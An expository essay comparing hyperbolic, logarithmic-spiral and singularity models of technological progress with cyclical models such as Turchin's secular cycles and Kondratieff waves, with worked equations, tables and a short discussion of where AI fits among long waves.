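# Logarithmic-spiral and singularity models of technological progress, and how they differ from cyclical models

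## The basic shapes: cycle, spiral, exponential, hyperbola and S-curve

People who look for a pattern in the long history of technology mostly find one of two. In a cyclical model, a society or economy returns to similar states at roughly constant intervals, as when slump follows boom every few decades. In a singularity model, change runs in one direction through leaps, which are qualitative changes, such as the origin of farming, that end one period of gradual growth and begin another. The leaps come ever faster, and in the strict version of the model each interval is shorter than the one before by the same factor. Such intervals add up to a finite total, so the series converges on a definite calendar date, written t*. Sergey Dobrolyubov (2019), in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase*, notes that estimates of this date cluster in the first half or the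 middle of the twenty-first century.

Such a series can be drawn as a logarithmic spiral, a curve whose distance from its centre changes by the same factor at every turn. Plotting the rate of leaps against time gives a hyperbola. The main alternatives to the hyperbola as descriptions of growth are two more familiar curves, the exponential and the S-curve. Writers disagree partly about which curve fits the record, and partly because some use the name of one curve for another.

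### The cycle

The simplest cycle is a sine wave:

x(t) = m + A·sin(2πt/P)

Here m is the average level, A is the size of the swing and P is the period, the time from one peak to the next. With m = 10, A = 2 and a period of 50 years:

| Year | 0 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 | 62.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

A mathematical cycle with a 50-year period repeats the same values every 50 years indefinitely. Historical cycles are much less regular. David LePoire's *Exploring Time Patterns in Big History* describes American political crises about 72 years apart and dynastic periods of about 375 years in Russia and China. These count as cycles because their intervals don't tend to grow or shrink.

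### Three ways to grow

Exponential growth is growth in proportion to size. If N is the quantity and dN/dt is the speed at which it changes, then

dN/dt = rN

where r is a constant growth rate. The solution is N = N₀·e^(rt), with N₀ the starting value, and the time N takes to double is always ln 2 / r. Start with 2 of something and let it grow at 2% a year:

| Year | N | Growth rate | Years to next doubling |
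|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 34.7 |
| 34.7 | 4 | 2% | 34.7 |
| 69.3 | 8 | 2% | 34.7 |
| 104.0 | 16 | 2% | 34.7 |

Hyperbolic growth needs only one change. The growth rate itself now rises in proportion to N:

dN/dt = N²/C

Dividing both sides by N gives a growth rate of N/C, so a quantity twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The solution is

N = C/(t* − t)

and it's easy to check: the speed of change of C/(t* − t) is C/(t* − t)², which is N²/C. To start at the same place as the exponential, with N = 2 and growth of 2% a year, C has to be 100 and t* has to be year 50.

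| Year | N | Growth rate | Years to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 25 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 12.5 |
| 37.5 | 8 | 8% | 6.25 |
| 43.75 | 16 | 16% | 3.13 |
| 46.88 | 32 | 32% | 1.56 |

Each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years. At year 50 the formula divides by zero, so the curve has a finite-time singularity there. The exponential also doubles infinitely many times, but each doubling takes 34.7 years, so its value is finite at every date.

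*Financial bubbles* (2014), a paper on market crashes, gives a version of this without calculus. A population of two grows at 2% until it has doubled, then at 4% until it has doubled again, then at 8%, and so on. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … equals 2, the population reaches infinity after 69.3 years. The smooth hyperbola gets there sooner, in 50 years, because its growth rate rises continuously rather than only at each doubling.

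The squared term isn't special. The general equation is

dN/dt = R·N^(1+δ)

with R a constant, and any δ above zero, however small, produces a singularity. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) gives the solution as a power of the time remaining, (t* − t)^(−1/δ). With δ = 1 it is the hyperbola. With δ = 0 it is the exponential, which has a value at every date, whereas the others cease to exist after t*. The exponential therefore sits exactly on the border. In practice the border is blurry: the time to the singularity is one divided by δ times the starting growth rate, so at 2% a year a δ of 0.1 puts it 500 years off, and over a few decades that curve and a plain exponential would look much the same.

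The date t* also depends on the starting value. In the hyperbola above, t* comes C/N₀ years after the start, so starting at 4 instead of 2 moves it from year 50 to year 25. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* uses the mathematical term "movable" for such a singularity, because the equation alone guarantees that it will occur but the starting value determines when.

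Logistic growth is the S-curve. It adds a ceiling K, which ecologists call the carrying capacity:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N nears K the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The textbook case is a species on an island with limited food, and *Financial bubbles* cites the sheep that settlers brought to Tasmania around 1800. With r = 2%, a start at 2 and a ceiling of 100:

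| Year | Logistic N | Growth rate | Exponential N, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.96% | 2 |
| 100 | 13.1 | 1.74% | 14.8 |
| 200 | 52.7 | 0.95% | 109 |
| 300 | 89.2 | 0.22% | 807 |
| 400 | 98.4 | 0.03% | 5,962 |

The inflection point, where the curve starts to flatten, comes at half the ceiling, here in about year 195. There's no singularity because N can never pass K. Over the first century the two curves differ by about a tenth, so they would be hard to tell apart with rough data up to year 100.

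The S-curve levels off only because its ceiling, K, is fixed. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* writes the logistic equation as dN/dt = rN(K − N) and shows that the singularity returns if K stays far enough ahead of N. If K is always twice N, the equation becomes dN/dt = rN², which gives the hyperbola. In the usual form, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), the same moving ceiling gives only exponential growth at half the rate. So technology that keeps raising the ceiling isn't enough to produce a singularity, because whether one occurs also depends on how the growth rate responds to the extra room.

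### How the curves look on a graph

On an ordinary graph, the exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves are hard to tell apart by eye, at least until the logistic curve bends over, because all three rise slowly and then steeply. They are easier to distinguish on a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. There the exponential is a straight line with slope r. The logistic curve starts out along nearly the same line, then flattens out at K. The hyperbola gets steeper all the way to t*.

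For the hyperbola to plot as a straight line, the horizontal axis must also be logarithmic and must show the time remaining, x = t* − t, instead of the date. Then log N = log C − log x, which is a straight line with slope −1, and the exponential becomes a curve. One must choose t* before drawing the graph. Moving t* by 20 years has no visible effect on a point half a billion years back, but it shifts a point from 1950 considerably, so in practice the last few points almost entirely determine t*.

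A hyperbola has no moment when it "takes off", because every stretch of it looks like every other stretch on a log-log plot. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes this point about population and economic growth, noting that a hyperbola's growth rate rises steadily throughout. The sudden take-off that people see on an ordinary graph is an effect of the scale.

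### From a series of leaps to a hyperbola

So far N has been a smooth quantity, but singularity models of technology usually start from a milestone list, which is a dated list of discrete leaps that an author has chosen. LePoire gives a small example using major divisions in the Christian church between the years 313 and 1648. The intervals are 750, 324, 139, 92 and 39 years, and on average each is shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.1. If the series had continued at that ratio, the remaining intervals would have added up to about 36 years, giving a convergence date around 1684. That date passed without a convergence.

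Alexander Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, wrote the general form, which he fitted to 19 turning points from the origin of life to the information age:

t_n = t* − T/α^n

Leap n (n = 0, 1, 2, ...) occurs at date t_n, and T is the time from leap 0 to the convergence date. The acceleration ratio, α, is the factor by which each interval between leaps is shorter than the one before.

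To see that it does this, work with the time remaining at leap n, which is x_n = T/α^n. The interval to the next leap is the difference between two successive values:

T/α^n − T/α^(n+1) = x_n·(1 − 1/α)

The wait for the next leap is always the same fraction of the time remaining, x_n. Since x_n shrinks by a factor of α at each leap, each wait is 1/α as long as the one before.

The rate of leaps is one divided by the wait:

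rate = 1/[x_n·(1 − 1/α)] = C/(t* − t_n), with C = α/(α − 1)

This is the hyperbola again, with the rate of leaps in place of N. The converse also holds. If the rate is C/x when the time remaining is x, and the wait for the next leap is one divided by the rate, then each leap multiplies the time remaining by the constant factor 1 − 1/C, so α = C/(C − 1). A converging series of leaps and a hyperbolic rate of leaps therefore describe the same pattern.

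In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Andrey Korotayev illustrates the hyperbola with the constant C rounded to 2. Leaps come about once every thousand years when the singularity date, t*, is two thousand years away, and about once a century when it is two hundred years away. The rate rises tenfold each time the remaining time falls tenfold.

Korotayev also fitted C directly, so his values can be compared with those implied by α. Panov's α of 2.67 implies a C of 2.67/1.67, or 1.60. Korotayev's fit to Panov's list, with the convergence date free to vary, gave 1.886/x^1.01. The constant is higher than 1.60 mostly because the exponent is slightly above 1, which makes a difference over billions of years. At a million years before t*, x^0.01 is about 1.15, so the effective constant is 1.64. For 27 milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, the fit was 2.054/x^1.003, which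 gives an effective constant of about 1.97 at the same distance. That corresponds to an α of almost exactly 2, meaning that the time remaining halves with each leap.

The two values of α needn't conflict, because Modis divided history more finely than Panov, and a finer division gives a smaller ratio. Deleting every second leap from a perfect sequence with α = 2.67 leaves a perfect sequence with α = 7.13 and C = 1.16 that converges on the same date, t*. The number of leaps an author counts therefore affects α but, at least in the ideal case, not t*.

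The formula also helps with a confusion over names. Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the idea popular, calls the acceleration exponential. Korotayev objects that an exponential has no singularity and that Kurzweil's own chart follows a hyperbola. Korotayev is right about the rate of leaps per year. There is an exponential in the picture, though. Taking logarithms of Panov's formula gives

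log(t* − t_n) = log T − n·log α

which is a straight line when n is on the horizontal axis. The time remaining shrinks exponentially with the number of leaps, while the rate of leaps grows hyperbolically with the calendar.

### Winding the leaps into a spiral

In polar coordinates, where a point has a distance r from the centre and an angle θ around it, a logarithmic spiral is

r = a·e^(bθ)

To turn the leaps into a spiral, let the radius be the time remaining and let each leap take one full turn, an angle of 2π. At leap n the angle is 2πn and the radius has to be T/α^n. That requires a = T and

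b = −ln α / 2π

The minus sign means the curve winds inwards. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit point out the same correspondence in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, a paper on stock-market bubbles, where the price peaks before a crash come at intervals that shrink by a constant ratio. They measure where the spiral crosses a straight line through its centre, and the crossings form a geometric series with ratio e^(πb), the factor for half a turn. The factor for a whole turn is e^(2πb).

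For Panov's numbers, α = 2.67 and T = 4 billion years, ln α is 0.982 and b is 0.156 in size. The curve crosses any circle around the centre at an angle of about 9 degrees. The leaps fall as follows:

| Leap (turn) | Years left until t* (radius) | Years to next leap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1 | 1.5 billion | 940 million |
| 2 | 561 million | 351 million |
| 5 | 29 million | 18 million |
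| 10 | 217,000 | 136,000 |
| 15 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 12 | 7 |
| 22 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 23 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The sequence takes ln(4 billion)/ln 2.67 = 22.5 leaps, or turns, to go from four billion years before t* to one year before it, so it passes the one-year mark between leap 22 and leap 23. Six more leaps would bring it within a day of t*, and infinitely many would remain after that.

All those turns still have a finite total length. Each turn is an exact copy of the one outside it, 2.67 times smaller, so the lengths form the same kind of shrinking series as the intervals. Measured in the same units as the radius, the first turn is about 16 billion years long and the whole curve, down to the centre, about 26 billion. Magnifying the picture by 2.67 leaves it unchanged, so someone who sees only the shape can't tell how close to the centre they are.

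I think the spiral is also more than a decoration because a point tracing it in real time would move along the curve at constant speed. The length of curve left to travel is always about 6.5 times the radius, and the radius falls by one year every year. The point goes round faster and faster only because the turns get smaller. Its turning rate at any instant is 1/(x·ln α), or about 1.02/x for these numbers. This is lower than the 1.60/x of the last section, which is the average rate over the whole wait until the next leap, because the turning speeds up during the wait. Both rates are hyperbolas with the same convergence date.

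### Circle, helix and spiral

Panov's formula breaks down at α = 1, because T/1^n equals T for every n, which puts all the leaps on one date. The constant C is also undefined, because its denominator is zero. Both fail because equal intervals never converge, so there is no t* from which to measure the time remaining. The radius can instead represent the interval to the next leap. For any α above 1, that interval is a fixed fraction of the time remaining, so this change alters the spiral's size but not its shape. At α = 1, b is zero and the radius is constant, so the spiral becomes a circle, with one lap for each interval.

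A circle suits a pure cycle, in which each lap ends where it began. If the cycle follows a rising trend, each lap ends higher up, and the curve in three dimensions is a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. If the cycle in the first table rises by 4 per period, the level at the start of each lap goes 10, 14, 18 while the period stays at 50 years. Dobrolyubov's own model of social evolution is similar. In it, societies repeatedly unite by administration and then grow into a single people, each time on a larger scale. The main transformations fall at T(n) = −11214 + 1893n, so they are 1,893 years apart and the eighth comes in AD 3930. Dobrolyubov calls that endpoint a singularity, but only metaphorically, because nothing in the equation becomes infinite.

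If α is below 1, the intervals lengthen. The spiral unwinds outwards, and the waits add up to an infinite total, so no convergence date lies ahead. There is one behind, since the intervals shrink when one follows them back in time. Starting each series with an interval of 100 years:

| α | Successive intervals, in years | Curve | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | Inward spiral | 200 years after the first leap |
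| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | Circle, or helix on a rising trend | None |
| 0.5 | 100, 200, 400, 800 | Outward spiral | 100 years before the first leap |

Everyday English uses "spiral" for both of the last two shapes. A spiral staircase is a helix, and a writer who says that history moves in a spiral may mean only that it repeats itself at a higher level each time. A cyclical model can include any amount of such progress, as long as α stays at 1.

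## The cyclical view: change that repeats

Cyclical theories of society are much older than singularity models. Grinin, Korotayev and Herrmann (2010), in *Introduction. History & Mathematics*, credit Polybius, Ibn Khaldun, Machiavelli and Vico with the first more or less scientific theories of history, all of them cyclical. Modern versions specify the length of the cycle, which is two to three centuries for the population of an agrarian state and about fifty years for the world economy.

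### Constitutions, dynasties and ages

Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, thought that constitutions follow one another in a fixed order. One-man rule degenerates into tyranny, and leading citizens overthrow the tyrant and set up an aristocracy. Their heirs become an oligarchy, the people revolt and found a democracy, and democracy decays into mob rule until a strong leader takes over and the cycle begins again. Each good government decays when it passes to people who never suffered under the last bad one and so see no point in restraint.

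Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African historian, thought most dynasties lasted three generations of about forty years each. In his account, a group takes power through its solidarity, or *asabiya*, and loses that solidarity in the comfort that power brings. *The Demographic-Wealth model for cliodynamics*, by Wittmann and Kuehn (2024), sets out the fiscal side of this cycle in seven steps (cliodynamics is the mathematical modelling of history). A young dynasty spends little and taxes lightly, so its population grows. Prosperity brings heavier spending on luxury, security and officials. When the population stops growing, the ruler can keep up this spending only by raising taxes, which ruins the economy and ends in famine or revolt. *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires* (2015) treats asabiya as a variable in a pair of equations. Asabiya grows fastest while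 the population is small and stops growing when the population reaches a critical size, so it starts to fall before the population does.

Giambattista Vico, a Neapolitan philosopher of the early eighteenth century, held that every nation passes through an age of gods, an age of heroes and an age of men, then relapses into barbarism and starts again. His main example of a second round was medieval Europe, whose lords and serfs resembled the nobles and dependants of early Greece and Rome. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood read this as a spiral rather than a circle, because medieval barbarism was Christian and Homeric barbarism was pagan. A helix fits Vico's account better than a circle or a shrinking spiral, because the rounds differ but he doesn't claim that they speed up. The fit is loose, though, since Europe had completed only one round by his day and he gives no quantity that rises from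 one round to the next.

### Population, elites and the state

In *Secular cycles* (2009), the ecologist Peter Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov trace a cycle through population, wages, elite numbers, state finances and unrest in England, France, Russia and Rome. They call it "secular" because it lasts for centuries. At the start land is plentiful, wages are good and the population grows. As the population nears the number the land can feed, food prices rise and real wages fall. The elite also grows until it has more members than there are posts, and the rivals form factions. Meanwhile the state takes on more soldiers and officials than its taxes can pay for. Bankruptcy, elite rebellion and popular revolt then come close together, and the population falls until land is plentiful again. The sociologist Jack Goldstone had proposed the parts about elites and state finance in 1991.

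Hunger alone wouldn't produce this cycle. Turchin (2009) points out in *Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies* that scarcity affects a population immediately, so a population that merely runs short of land follows an S-curve and levels off at its ceiling. A cycle needs a delayed response, as when predators keep killing prey for some time after the prey have become scarce. The standard predator-prey equations give a period of about 2π/r, where r is the natural growth rate, which is between 210 and 310 years at 2% to 3% a year.

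Turchin's demographic-fiscal model of 2003 puts the delay in the state's treasury:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/k)

dS/dt = ρN(1 − N/k) − βN

k = k₀ + cS/(s₀ + S)

N is the population and S is the state's reserves, in grain, which can't go below zero. The expression 1 − N/k is the surplus per head, as a share of its maximum. The state taxes this surplus at a rate set by ρ and spends β per head. The population ceiling, k, rises with the reserves, because a solvent state keeps the peace, and peasants can then farm land far from any fortress. Without a state the ceiling is k₀, and reserves can't lift it above k₀ + c.

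With the values that Wittmann and Kuehn use (r = 0.02, ρ = 1, β = 0.25, k₀ = 1, c = 3, s₀ = 10), and a start at N = 0.5 with an empty treasury, a numerical solution runs roughly as follows:

| Year | Population N | Ceiling k | Surplus per head | Reserves S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 2.7 | 0.65 | 14 |
| 100 | 1.69 | 3.3 | 0.49 | 35 |
| 160 | 2.63 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 49 |
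| 200 | 3.03 | 3.4 | 0.11 | 40 |
| 240 | 3.08 | 2.6 | −0.17 | 12 |
| 246 | 2.9 | 1.0 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 300 | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0 |

For about thirty years the ceiling rises faster than the population, and surplus per head goes up. Then the population starts to catch up with the ceiling, and around year 160 surplus per head drops below β/ρ, or a quarter, the level needed for taxes to cover spending. The treasury starts to drain, but its reserves are large enough for the population to keep growing for nearly seventy more years. By about year 227 the shrinking reserves have lowered the ceiling to the level of the population. People then produce less than they eat, and the remaining reserves run out in under twenty years. The state fails around year 246, the ceiling falls back to 1, and the population halves over the next 35 years.

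The population then settles at 1, where there is no surplus to tax, and a new state can't fill its treasury unless N falls below 0.75. The model therefore explains a collapse but not why collapses would repeat, since Wittmann and Kuehn conclude that another cycle needs an outside change, either a loss of people or a gift of reserves.

To get repetition, Turchin and Korotayev added internal warfare, W, in 2006:

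dN/dt = r₀N(1 − N/(k_max − cW)) − δNW

dS/dt = ρ₀N(1 − N/(k_max − cW)) − βN

dW/dt = aN² − bW − hS

Conflicts break out in proportion to N², as do encounters between people. They die down at the rate b, and the state's reserves suppress them at the rate h (α in the original). War kills people directly and also lowers the population ceiling. With b at 5% a year, a war still has half its intensity 14 years after its causes have gone. The killing therefore continues until the population is well below what the land can feed. Surplus then returns and a new state can form. For growth rates of 1% to 2% a year, Turchin reports cycles of roughly 200 years.

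### The historical cases

Turchin tested the theory by dividing each cycle into a phase of population growth and a phase of decline, then counting revolts, civil wars and similar events per decade in each phase. The lengths below follow from the dates Turchin gives.

| Cycle | Dates | Length in years | Unrest, growth phase | Unrest, decline phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, Republic | 350–30 BC | 320 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
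| Rome, Principate | 30 BC–AD 285 | 314 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| England, Plantagenet | 1151–1485 | 334 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| England, Tudor | 1486–1730 | 244 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| France, Capetian | 1216–1450 | 234 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| France, Valois | 1451–1660 | 209 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Russia, Muscovite | 1465–1615 | 150 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| China, Western Han | 200 BC–AD 40 | 239 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| China, Eastern Han | 40–220 | 180 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
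| China, Sui | 550–630 | 80 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| China, Tang | 630–770 | 140 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| China, Northern Sung | 960–1160 | 200 | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| China, Yuan | 1250–1410 | 160 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| China, Ming | 1410–1650 | 240 | 2.8 | 13.1 |
| China, Qing | 1650–1880 | 230 | 5.0 | 10.8 |

Unrest is higher in the decline phase in all fifteen cases, but part of this pattern may come from how people were counted. Chinese population figures come from tax registers, and Turchin concedes that when the number of households drops in a time of trouble, it's often hard to tell whether people had died or officials had lost track of them. If officials had lost track, unrest would make the population appear to fall even if it hadn't.

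Archaeology avoids this problem because rubbish doesn't depend on officials. People in Novgorod, in north-western Russia, laid new planks over their muddy streets every 20 to 30 years for six centuries, and tree rings date each layer. Lost shoes, locks, cloth and amber beads piled up fastest in the twelfth century and again around 1400, which fits two cycles. Tamara Lewit's survey of settlements in the western Roman Empire also shows two rises and falls between the first century BC and the fifth century AD. The third-century dip is deepest in the regions that suffered most from invasion. This is evidence that the dip was real, though invasion is a cause largely outside the model.

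The wider evidence is more limited than the volume of writing suggests. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) found 127 relevant works, about a third of them by Turchin. Far more of these works apply the theory than test it.

### Kondratieff waves

Nikolai Kondratieff, a Russian economist of the 1920s, proposed a much shorter cycle. According to *Long-Wave Economic Cycles*, Kondratieff took figures for prices, interest rates, coal, iron and lead in the United States, England, France and Germany between 1790 and 1920, removed the long-term trend, and smoothed the rest with a nine-year average to remove shorter cycles. The resulting series rose and fell about every fifty years. Critics objected to the trend curves, some of which were cubic functions with no economic meaning, because the choice of curve affects which waves are left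 once the trend is removed.

Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, collect the usual dates, including those that later writers added:

| Wave | Upswing begins | Downswing begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1790 | 1810–17 |
| 2 | 1844–51 | 1870–75 |
| 3 | 1890–96 | 1914–29 |
| 4 | 1939–50 | 1968–74 |
| 5 | 1984–91 | 2008–10? |

In the downswing of a long wave, output usually keeps growing, but more slowly. Most economists who accept long waves now trace them to technology, following Joseph Schumpeter's idea that innovations come in clusters. Carlota Perez developed the best-known version in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She dates five revolutions by a symbolic first event: Arkwright's water-powered mill (1771), the Rocket locomotive (1829), Carnegie's steelworks (1875), the Model T Ford (1908) and Intel's microprocessor (1971).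 Each begins with an installation period, in which heavy speculative investment funds the new industries and their infrastructure. After a crash, a deployment period begins, in which governments adapt their institutions and the technology spreads through the whole economy. Eventually its markets become saturated, and investors with idle capital look for the next revolution.

Korotayev and Tsirel tested for the waves by applying spectral analysis to annual growth rates of world output from 1871 to 2007. Spectral analysis splits a series into regular waves of different periods and measures how much of the variation each explains. The raw series had a peak at 52 to 53 years, but it explained only about 5% of the variation and wasn't statistically significant. A stronger peak at 13 to 15 years came from the gaps between the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War.

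Korotayev and Tsirel then replaced all the values from 1914 to 1946 with an average, using the mean for those years (1.5%) in one version and the mean for the whole series (3.2%) in another. The long wave now dominated. Random series in which each year resembles the last also produce long swings. Allowing for that, they estimated that chance would produce a peak as high as theirs 6% to 7% of the time. The long wave's third harmonic, a wave a third as long (about 17 years), was also strong, and the estimated probability for the two together was between 4% and 5%. The two waves explain about a fifth of the variation, and the long wave moves world growth by half a percentage point either way.

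This is weak evidence. The result passes the usual 5% threshold only after the authors discard 33 of the 137 years and combine two peaks that they had already seen. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* reports the objection that there are too few observations for a rigorous spectral test. This objection is hard to answer, since 137 years hold only 2.6 waves of 52 years. The series is also too short for the method to cleanly separate a 45-year wave from a 60-year one. Rainer Metz found long waves in European output by a similar method but later withdrew the finding.

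Before 1870, the Kondratieff pattern fails at the world level. The theory predicts faster growth in upswings, but world output grew at about 1.3% a year in the upswing of 1851–75 and at 1.7% in the downswing that followed. Korotayev and Tsirel attribute this to China, whose output fell from about $247 billion to under $190 billion during the Taiping Rebellion. In Western countries alone, growth slowed from 2.5% to 2.2%, as the theory predicts. They argue that the world economy wasn't yet integrated enough to have a common rhythm. That's plausible, but the explanation came after the data had contradicted the theory. The source of the wave may also have moved since. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, find that developing countries now produce it.

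### Have the waves shortened?

A cycle and a turn of a spiral can look alike to people living through them, and the surest way to tell them apart is to compare the lengths of successive rounds. Whether the system returns to its old level is a weaker sign, because the answer depends on what one measures. Chinese population did return, falling from peaks of 50–60 million to under 20 million several times before the eleventh century. World output hardly ever returns to an old level, but its growth rate does, so a cycle in the growth rate appears as a helix when one measures output.

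Several economists think that Kondratieff waves are getting shorter, and Korotayev and Tsirel allow that the period may now be nearer 45 years. If each upswing starts in the middle of its date range, the intervals between starts are about 58, 46, 52 and 43 years, an uneven decline with an average acceleration ratio of 1.10. But a constant 50-year wave that began in 1793 would have started again in 1843, 1893, 1943 and 1993, which misses the ranges by two years at most, so the dates fit either pattern. Even if the shortening is real, a ratio of 1.10 gives a convergence date around the year 2400, centuries after the twenty-first-century dates of the singularity models.

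Perez's dates make a better test because they are single years. The intervals are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Someone who knew of only the first four revolutions would have seen a clear spiral, with a ratio of about 1.33, and would have expected the next revolution around 1933, but the microprocessor came 38 years later.

China has the longest run of secular cycles, and their lengths don't shrink either. The Western Han cycle lasted 239 years, and the Qing cycle, seven cycles later, lasted 230. If each cycle had been even 1.10 times as long as the next, the Qing cycle would have lasted only about 120 years. In Rome, England and France the second cycle is shorter than the first, but two cycles are too few to establish a ratio.

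Korotayev and Tsirel also made a forecast that depends on whether the waves are getting shorter. If the period is constant, the slump of 2008–09 was only a dip between two peaks, and a new upswing would reach its maximum in 2018–20. If the waves are shortening, the slump was the start of a long downswing. World growth in 2018 and 2019 was slower than in the mid-2000s, which counts against the constant-period forecast. The pandemic contraction of 2020 is weak evidence either way, because its cause came from outside the economy.

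### Artificial intelligence as a long wave

Writers in Perez's tradition disagree about where artificial intelligence belongs. Perez's 2024 essay *What Is AI's Place in History?* argues that AI is a development within the information revolution that began in 1971, rather than the start of a new one. The investor Jerry Neumann made a similar argument in *AI Will Not Make You Rich* (2025), comparing AI to container shipping, which arrived late in the age of mass production and mostly benefited the shipping companies' customers. On this reading, the AI boom is the last big investment of an ageing wave, and the next revolution will come from some other technology.

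The alternative is that AI starts a sixth wave. The timing fits, since ChatGPT was released in 2022, 51 years after the microprocessor, and the intervals between Perez's technological revolutions average 50 years. This reading implies a crash after the investment boom, then two or three decades in which the technology spreads, and no comparable revolution until about 2070. A spiral model predicts a much shorter gap. If the last interval was 51 years and the acceleration ratio lies between 2 and 2.67, as in the milestone lists of Modis and Panov, the next leap would come between 2041 and 2048, and another between 2048 and 2060. A second technological revolution in the 2040s would be hard to fit into any long-wave theory. World economic growth could provide earlier evidence. Long waves have changed it by about half a percentage point, so a lasting rise of several points would be larger than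 any the cycle has produced.

### Cycles on a hyperbolic trend

Some researchers accept both patterns and look for a model that includes them. In *Introduction. On the Forms, Patterns and Modes of Evolutionary Development*, Grinin and Korotayev define "evolutionary cycles" as those in which a society falls back, but not as far as where it started, an idea they credit to Hegel. They see repeated collapse as a sign of a trap, a limit that a society can't overcome with the means it has. For farming societies, the limit was food.

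The trend and the cycle can point in opposite directions. *Secular Cycles and Millennial Trends* (Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina, 2006) compared population density with the frequency of war in a standard sample of world cultures and found almost no overall correlation (0.04), because two opposite effects cancelled out. The correlation was −0.44 among simple chiefdoms alone, as a cycle would produce, because war thins the population and peace lets it recover. But it was +0.98 across the averages for five levels of political complexity, because denser and more complex societies fought more often.

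They argue that the cycle helps to produce the trend. The ceiling on population has risen hyperbolically over the millennia, and they place most of the inventions that raised it in the crowded middle phase of each cycle, when land was short. Those inventions only postponed the collapse, but people kept them afterwards, so the next cycle started with a higher ceiling.

Niemeyer and Niemeyer (2015), in *Generating upward sweeps in population using the Turchin-Korotayev model*, got rising cycles from the equations with internal warfare by raising three constants in steps. These were the maximum ceiling, which went from 3 to 5 to 7, the growth rate and the deadliness of war. Population swept upward at each step. The equations can therefore produce a helix, but they put in the steps by hand, so the model doesn't explain where the progress comes from. Their last growth rate, 0.15, would mean 15%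 a year if time is in years, while the fastest modern growth that Turchin mentions is about 4%.

The physicist Sergei Kapitsa went further and proposed periods that get shorter. *Математическое моделирование общих законов пространственно-временного развития общества*, a Russian paper by Kuretova and Kurkina on the mathematics of social development, sets out his eleven epochs of human history. The first lasted a million years, and later ones 380,000, 140,000, 51,000 and so on, down to 45 years for the period from 1955 to 2000. On average, each epoch is 2.7 times as long as the next, almost the same ratio as Panov's. Each ends when world population has roughly tripled, and under hyperbolic growth each tripling takes less time than the last. Kuretova and Kurkina call the epochs cycles and try to explain them with equations for the spread of heat, with clusters of people in place of hot spots.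 Judged by their intervals, though, the epochs are turns of a spiral, except that the table gives the final period, from 2000 to 2045, the same 45 years as the one before it.

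## The spiral view: leaps that come ever faster

The idea that gradual growth ends in a leap is older than any attempt to date the leaps. Hegel pointed out in the *Science of Logic* (1812–16) that a thing can change in amount for a long time without changing in kind, until a little more change turns it into something else. Water, for example, gets steadily warmer and then becomes steam. He called a series of such turning points a nodal line.

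Friedrich Engels turned this into a general law, the transformation of quantity into quality, in *Anti-Dühring* (1878). He cited Napoleon, who reckoned that two Mamluk horsemen could beat three French ones, that a hundred of each were evenly matched, and that a thousand Frenchmen would always beat fifteen hundred Mamluks. The French were poorer riders but better drilled, and drill only matters in large formations. Lenin supplied the image of the spiral in an encyclopaedia article on Marx, written in 1914, which described development as going back over earlier stages on a higher level, by leaps and breaks instead of in a straight line.

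Lenin's spiral is a helix, since he does not describe the later turns as quicker. Engels did think that science was speeding up, and wrote in *Dialectics of Nature* that its progress since Copernicus had grown with the square of the time elapsed. But growth of this kind is finite at every date, so it would never reach a singularity. The dialectical tradition therefore has leaps and some acceleration, but no constant ratio and no convergence date. According to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, François Meyer made a first rough attempt at a converging series in 1947.

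### Why the intervals might shrink

Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian psychologist and historian, attributed the leaps to crises that societies bring on themselves. In his account, people acquire tools and weapons more powerful than their customs can restrain, and then destroy their food supply or one another. The societies that survive find new restraints or a new way of making a living. Late Stone Age hunters killed off much of the large game, and farming followed. Iron was cheaper than bronze, so rulers could arm whole populations, and the resulting slaughter prompted the moral teachings of the Buddha, Confucius and the Greek philosophers.

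Panov extended the idea to life in general. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which poisoned most organisms, and those that could use oxygen took over. The winners in such a crisis usually already existed on the margins, as small mammals did under the dinosaurs. The mammals are an awkward case, though, because an asteroid caused that crisis, not the dinosaurs themselves.

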